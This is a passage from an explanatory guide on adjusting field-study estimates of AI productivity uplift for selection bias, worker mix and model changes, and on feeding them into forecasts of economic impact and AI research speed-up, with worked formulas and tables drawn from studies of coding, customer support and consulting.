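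| What could make it too low | Fast-improving recruits serve as a comparison group | Nothing obvious here, though at another hospital the volunteers were already quick | Some non-adopters used AI, and part of the early adopters' lead may have faded |
| Whether trials agree | On the direction, but the gain in speed ranges from 1 to 22% | Yes for notes, while visits remain untested | Unclear, from 19% slower work to 26% more pull requests with other tools |

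The correction should therefore differ by outcome. For time spent on notes, the trials suggest that opting in adds little bias, so a standard deviation of a few hundredths of a log point for the bias seems enough. For support agents, selection seems mild, but the choice of statistical method alone moves the estimate between 10 and 29 per cent. Pull requests need the largest standard deviation, probably 0.10 log points or more, because developers chose both when to adopt the tools and what to work on, and no trial has tested the same tools in a similar company. The expected bias for pull requests could reasonably be close to zero, since there are good reasons to expect error in either direction.

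### Other people, tasks and models

The corrected estimate still describes the study's adopters. If the forecast concerns a different mix of people, the simplest adjustment is to weight each group's gain by its share of that mix. Suppose the 0.15 comes from a study in which 60 per cent of adopters were novices, who gained 0.20, and the rest were experienced staff, who gained 0.075. In a workforce with 30 per cent novices, the average gain would be 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.075, or 0.11. This works only for characteristics the study measured and groups it included, so it cannot estimate the gain for lawyers if the study had none.

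AI's estimated effect on productivity can change from positive to negative depending on the tasks studied. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by the economist Alex Imas updated to March 2026, describes an experiment with 758 management consultants who used GPT-4. They worked 25 per cent faster and produced better results on tasks that suited the model, but on tasks beyond its abilities they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it. A forecaster who knows only the average gain on suitable tasks should therefore estimate what share of the target job consists of similar tasks.

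For a newer model, the forecaster can scale the estimate up if someone has compared both models on similar work. Without such a comparison, it is better to widen the range than to assume a trend. The reweighting above multiplies the effect by 0.75. Suppose the forecaster is unsure of that multiplier, partly because the model will be different, and gives it a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the adjusted gain is then

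√(0.75² × 0.117² + 0.15² × 0.25² + 0.117² × 0.25²) = 0.10

and the 95 per cent range runs from about −0.08 to 0.31, around a central figure of 0.11.

### People who have not adopted yet

A forecast of what happens as AI use spreads needs the gain among the next people to adopt, which economists call the marginal effect. It can be far from the average:

gain among new adopters = (new share × new average − old share × old average) / (new share − old share)

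If use rises from 40 to 70 per cent of a workforce and the average gain among users falls from 0.15 to 0.12, the new adopters gain only (0.7 × 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.15) / 0.3, or 0.08. A small fall in the average can therefore mean that new adopters gain just over half as much as earlier ones.

Later adopters may gain less from AI because people who expected smaller gains waited longer to adopt it. This explanation depends on people judging their own gains well, and the developers in METR's first trial judged theirs poorly.

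There are also good reasons to expect larger gains among late adopters, who start with better models and have colleagues who can show them what works. They may also include more novices, who gained most in several studies. Imas argues that adoption probably depends on things other than the size of the gain. Controlled studies mostly find larger gains for less skilled workers, while surveys find more use among the better paid. In one survey, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. If that pattern holds, many of the workers who would gain most haven't started using AI.

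But novices don't always gain more. In a trial that Imas summarises, 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs got either an AI business adviser or an ordinary guide. With the adviser, businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those that had been struggling did 8 to 10 per cent worse.

A firm can measure the marginal effect directly by offering training or a personal demonstration to a random half of its remaining non-users. This effect can't be estimated from staggered data alone. The result applies to the people the offer persuades to adopt, who are probably similar to those who would adopt next.

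### Whether field estimates run too high or too low

Some readers think field studies generally overstate uplift, because enthusiasts adopt first and stricter comparisons have often lowered the estimates. This view would gain support if tools known to be useless showed "gains" in the same kind of study, or if random offers to reluctant workers produced much smaller effects than voluntary adoption. It would also gain support if late adopters gained less than early ones on the same model, at least as a warning against applying the estimates to everyone.

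Others think the studies understate uplift. Comparison groups increasingly use AI, people who depend on it avoid trials, and studies of individual workers miss what teams gain by reorganising around it. Imas expects training and reorganisation to release gains that don't yet show up. The best evidence for this view would be trials that give whole teams access and find more uplift than trials of individuals, or trials that randomise start dates and find that practised users do much better than beginners on the same model.

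The two views are often about different effects. A study can overstate what a 2024 tool did for its first users and still understate what a current model will do for most of the workforce. Comparisons with trials show no consistent direction of bias in estimates of what past adopters gained, so an expected bias near zero is a sensible starting point unless the details of a rollout suggest otherwise. The case for understatement is stronger for current models, because most of the estimates describe older and weaker tools. That understatement belongs in the adjustment for a newer model, with its own uncertainty. Shrinking the selection correction to account for better models would combine the two errors, and forecasters couldn't then update each one separately as new evidence arrived.

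## Using corrected estimates in forecasts of AI progress and economic impact

A forecast usually concerns something much larger than any study measured, such as national output or the pace of AI research. A forecaster with a corrected estimate still has to decide how much of that larger total the estimate applies to, and that decision can change the forecast more than the correction did.

### From a saving per task to the economy

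Economists often start by multiplying three numbers:

gain in productivity = share of work affected × adoption × saving per task

Suppose AI can help with a fifth of an economy's work, measured by cost. If people use it for half of that work, and it cuts the cost of that half by 20 per cent, the economy saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2 per cent of its total costs. This is a reasonable approximation when the savings are small, but it leaves out new products and changes in what people choose to work on.

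Forecasts should multiply an effect on adopters by the share of people who use the tool, and an intention-to-treat effect by the share who have access. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment, for example, the average of 1.3 hours saved on email per licence already includes people who barely used the tool. Multiplying it by the 36 per cent of workers who became regular users because they had a licence would therefore understate the time saved.

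Forecasters also need to convert output gains into time savings. If support agents resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour, each issue takes 1/1.15 of the time it used to, a saving of 13 per cent. The difference between the two percentages grows with the gain. A 100 per cent increase in hourly output saves 50 per cent of the time.

The best-known projection of this kind is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu took about 20 per cent of work as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worth automating 23 per cent of that within ten years. The saving per task was an average of two results. An online experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent, and an early version of *Generative AI at Work* had found a 14 per cent gain among support agents.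 The average, 27 per cent of labour costs, comes to about 14.4 per cent of total costs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is 0.66 per cent productivity growth over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts this with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

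Half of Acemoglu's average therefore comes from the staggered rollout in which the estimate ranged from 10 to 29 per cent depending on the statistical method. Replacing the 14 per cent estimate with 10 or 29 per cent changes the ten-year gain to 0.61 or 0.84 per cent. Raising the share of exposed work that is worth automating from 23 to 50 per cent would change it to 1.4 per cent. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, so this adoption figure was probably the weakest input, and correcting for selection would not have fixed it.

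Forecasts also depend on which studies they use. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) put typical productivity gains at 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, with generally lower gains in natural experiments. Over 70 per cent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, which make up only part of most jobs.

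Some later projections use no field estimates. Imas summarises a survey in which nearly 750 finance chiefs reported on AI's effects at their firms. Their answers implied that AI had raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They expected the gains to roughly double in 2026. The finance chiefs perceived much larger gains than their firms' revenue implied, which may be because the benefits take time to reach sales or because the finance chiefs were too optimistic.

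National statistics have a different weakness. Imas reads the newest American figures as showing signs of AI gains, and cites the economist Jason Furman's observation that labour productivity is 2.2 per cent above the level the Congressional Budget Office forecast in January 2020. The forecast serves as the comparison group, but the gap also includes the effects of the pandemic and everything else the forecasters didn't foresee.

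### What AI coding was worth in 2024

The estimated dollar value of AI-written code can depend heavily on the uplift figure used. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI. To do this, they paired functions that people had written in 2018, before capable models existed, with AI-written functions that did much the same job. One model described each human-written function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. They then measured the share of each developer's public code that AI had written in each quarter and related it to the number of commits, with a separate intercept for every developer and every quarter.

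To put a dollar value on the result, they multiplied the estimated rise in output by what the United States spends on wages for coding. The version published in *Science*, Daniotti (2026), changed nearly every input:

| | June 2025 version | *Science* version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American Python functions written by AI, end of 2024 | 30% | 29% |
| Rise in commits at that share | 2.4% | 3.6% |
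| Annual wages for coding | $400 to 600 billion | $637 to 1,063 billion |
| Value of AI coding, own estimate | $9.6 to 14.4 billion | $23 to 38 billion |
| Rise in productivity, other causal studies | About 16% | 6.0 to 15.7% |
| Value of AI coding, other causal studies | $64 to 96 billion | $38 to 167 billion |

The researchers' estimate of the value grew about two and a half times between versions. The larger wage bill accounts for slightly more of that growth than the larger effect on commits.

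The values based on other studies depend on how the researchers combined those studies' results. In the first version, the 16 per cent is an average of three figures. Two come from experiments in which AI cut the time for coding tasks by 55 and 21 per cent, and the researchers multiplied each by AI's 30 per cent share of code. The third is the 26 per cent from the three GitHub Copilot trials, which they did not scale. That figure is the rise in pull requests among developers who took up the tool, so applying it to all American coding assumes that every developer took it up. If half did, the average would be about 12 per cent and the value $48 to 72 billion. The first version also gives a value of $33 to 49 billion, based on results on commits and pull requests from one trial and two natural experiments.

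The 3.6 per cent isn't a clean causal estimate either, because developers choose how much to use AI each quarter and may use it more when they have more code to write. As a placebo test, Daniotti and colleagues checked the years before AI coding tools existed, when any code classified as AI-written was a classifier mistake. These mistakes did not predict output, so the estimate isn't just a result of active developers writing code that looks more like AI's. The test can't show whether developers turn to AI in busy quarters, because the tools did not exist then. Classifier mistakes push the estimate down, since random errors in measuring AI use weaken its measured relationship with output.

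Multiplying average use by average gain overstates the total if the heaviest users gain least. In the *Science* version, experienced developers' commits rose by 6.2 per cent at the average level of use, while early-career developers showed no significant gain. Yet the newest developers used AI for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for the most experienced.

All these values rest on the assumptions that the extra commits are worth as much as the average commit and that the price of code stays fixed. If AI makes code cheaper, customers gain at the expense of sellers. The *Science* version finds that allowing for this mainly affects the upper end of the range. Python made up about 17 per cent of code on GitHub, so if AI had helped only with Python, the value would fall to $4 to 6 billion.

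### Reported benefits and unchanged pay

If AI saves workers so much time, the effect might show up in their pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for it in Denmark, where they could link surveys of AI use to official pay records. Their 2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect early, such as accounting, customer support and software development.

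Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and offered training, 93 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work, 28 per cent used one daily and 19 per cent said it saved them more than an hour a day. But difference-in-differences estimates of the effect on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects above 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. Daily users and workers who reported large productivity gains showed no effect either.

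These findings are consistent, because a time saving can leave both pay and hours unchanged. Most chatbot users (85 per cent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. If chatbots made workers 5 per cent more productive and a fifth of that gain reached their pay within two years, earnings would rise by 1 per cent, which the study's results don't rule out. The study could not test for effects on output because its financial data on firms ended in 2022. Forecasters can use the study as evidence against a large early effect on pay, but not as evidence that uplift was zero.

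The comparison between adopters and others also assumes parallel trends. If people took up chatbots because their pay was about to stagnate, the comparison could hide a real gain. The most suggestive result was that adopters were more likely to have changed occupations by December 2024. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but people planning a career change may well be quicker to try AI.

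### Coding is one part of a project

Forecasts of AI progress need to know how much faster AI makes AI research, and coding is only part of that work. If coding takes a share p of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time spent on work other than coding, which AI leaves unchanged, and p/s is the time coding takes with AI. The next table uses a coding share (p) of 40 per cent and three figures from the company with the doubling target.

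| Figure used as the coding speed-up | s | Overall speed-up | Time for a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation estimate | 1.14 | 1.05 | 11.4 months |
| Headline estimate | 1.46 | 1.14 | 10.5 months |
| Raw rise in pull requests | 2.09 | 1.26 | 9.5 months |

If coding takes up 40 per cent of a project's time, the project would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast even if coding took no time. The overall gain is also less uncertain than the gain in coding speed. In the previous section, the corrected estimate from an invented study was a 16 per cent gain in coding speed, with a range from an 8 per cent loss to a 46 per cent gain. The overall gain for the project would be 6 per cent, with a range from a 3 per cent loss to a 14 per cent gain.

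The formula assumes that a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Researchers may be able to substitute one for the other, for example by running more experiments and spending less time choosing among them. A common alternative raises the coding speed-up to the power of coding's share, s^p, as Kwa did for Anthropic's code output. For the coding speed-ups in the table, this gives 1.05, 1.16 and 1.34, similar to the fixed-proportions results. But if coding becomes ten times as fast, the fixed-proportions formula gives 1.56 and the alternative gives 2.5. The choice of formula therefore matters mainly for forecasts of much stronger tools.

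Other work can also slow down. Suppose a project spends 40 per cent of its time on coding and 15 per cent on reviewing code, and AI makes coding 2.09 times as fast but increases review time by half. The overall speed-up is then 1.15, compared with 1.26 if review time stayed the same.

### More pull requests are not the same as faster coding

The coding speed-up in the formula is the time a piece of work used to take, divided by the time it takes now. A count of pull requests also depends on how many hours developers spend coding. Suppose a developer used to spend 16 hours a week coding and finish 8 pull requests, at 2 hours each. With AI she spends 20 hours coding and finishes 12. Her output has risen by 50 per cent, but each pull request takes 1 hour 40 minutes, so she is only 1.2 times as fast. Putting 1.5 into the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.15, but the correct figure is 1.07.

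The pull request count can also understate the speed-up. If each pull request contains more work than before, as seems to have happened at the company with the doubling target, the same count represents more progress. When agents work in the background, the developer's own time and the time until the code is ready can change by very different amounts. A forecaster needs the change in the developer's time to estimate labour costs, and the change in the time until the code is ready to estimate how soon a project will finish.

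Pull requests also vary in how much they matter to research. An AI company might merge twice as many by adding internal dashboards and tests, without learning any sooner whether a new training method works.

### Uplift in models of AI research

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses an overall speed-up of this kind. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. This multiplier already accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so a coding speed-up can't be used in its place. It excludes progress from increases in computing power. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half of all progress, a multiplier of 1.5 on algorithms raises the total rate by a factor of 1.25.

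The group's December 2025 model has separate inputs for coding, for the computing power available for experiments, and for researchers' skill in choosing which experiments to run. Field estimates of coding uplift are direct evidence for only the first. An error in the coding input can still grow, because in such a model faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a disagreement among people who have studied the use of AI inside these companies. Some see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

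Google's statements in late 2026 gave mixed accounts of how much AI was speeding up AI development. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its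 successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November.

Things may have changed between the two statements, but both could also be true of the same month. Suppose each further improvement takes 20 per cent more research effort than the last, and AI makes researchers 20 per cent more productive. Progress then continues at the same rate, with no acceleration, but it would have been a sixth slower without AI. A steady trend therefore doesn't show that uplift is zero, just as a rising trend doesn't show that AI caused the rise. More frequent releases are even weaker evidence, because a lab can release the same amount of progress in smaller steps.

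The October finding deserves more weight as evidence about speed because it comes from a formal assessment rather than an interview remark, but it is still one company's judgement of its own pace. For the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so forecasters shouldn't assume that one lab's figure applies to another.

### Two METR trials do not make a trend

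Forecasters also want to know how fast uplift is growing as models improve. Comparing studies by date can give the wrong answer, as the results for coding show. The first two rows come from studies that Imas summarises.

| Study | Developers and work | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | One set task, building a small web server | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | An internal evaluation at Google | −21% |
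| METR, early 2025 | Experienced developers on projects they knew well | +19% |
| METR, from August 2025 | Returning developers | −18% |
| METR, from August 2025 | New developers, many on smaller projects | −4% |

The models behind AI coding tools improved throughout the period these results cover. The decline in measured uplift until early 2025 is better explained by the move from a short, self-contained exercise to difficult work on large projects that developers already knew well. Reading the results as a trend would wrongly suggest that the tools got steadily worse until early 2025 and then suddenly improved.

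The change in results between METR's first and second trials is not a reliable measure of AI progress, even though the two designs are very similar. For returning developers, the measured effect moved from 19 per cent more time to 18 per cent less, so the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31 per cent. For new developers, the ratio fell by 19 per cent. If these were rates of progress, the tools would have improved nearly twice as fast for returning developers as for new ones over the same months.

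Noise makes both figures very uncertain. Assuming the trials are independent, the 95 per cent range is 5 to 50 per cent for returning developers and 2 to 34 per cent for new ones. The measured effect probably changed, but the tools were not the only possible cause, because pay, task choice and time recording had changed too. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. If they wrote more tests and documentation with AI, comparing completion times understates the benefit.

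Even the ten returning developers' results can't be compared directly with the 19 per cent slowdown, because that figure is an average over all sixteen original participants. Suppose AI slowed the ten who came back by only 5 per cent in the first trial and the other six by 42 per cent. The average would still be 19 per cent, but the returning developers would have gone from 5 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster. If METR identified them, a researcher could use the first trial's public data to check how they did. That check wouldn't account for any difference in the kinds of task they may have submitted the second time.

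To measure progress, a trial should include an old model alongside the new one. If METR had randomly assigned some tasks in the second trial to the tools of early 2025, it could have compared old and new tools with the same developers, pool of tasks and pay. The fixed-task pilot that compared Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 works this way. Such comparisons need planning, because companies retire old models and developers may refuse to return to them.

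### What to record beside an uplift figure

A forecaster who records only "15 per cent" can't tell later whether the figure applies to a new question. Recording the model, dates, population, outcome and horizon with the estimate prevents most of the mistakes described above. The examples below give these details for two of the main field estimates.

| | Customer support | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 15% | 14 to 22% |
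| Model | An assistant built on GPT-3 | Cursor and Claude Code, with no record of which models people used |
| Dates | Rollout mostly in late 2020, data to June 2021 | January 2024 to April 2026 |
| Population | Agents at one company, chosen by managers | Developers at one company who chose for themselves |
| Outcome | Issues resolved per hour | Merged pull requests per month |
| Horizon | Under a year after access | Averaged over the months of recorded use, with an event study to nine months |

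The population entry should specify whether the figure is an effect on adopters or an intention-to-treat effect, because that determines which adoption rate to multiply it by. The outcome entry should include the unit, so that forecasters don't put a rise in monthly pull requests into a formula that requires time per task. If the model entry is incomplete, as it is for coding here, the figure can't be used as a reference point for a trend across model releases.

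Forecasters should keep the published estimate, the expected bias and the standard deviation of that bias in separate columns. If someone later discovers that early adopters changed projects in the month they started using AI, forecasters can revise the expected bias without reconstructing the published estimate.
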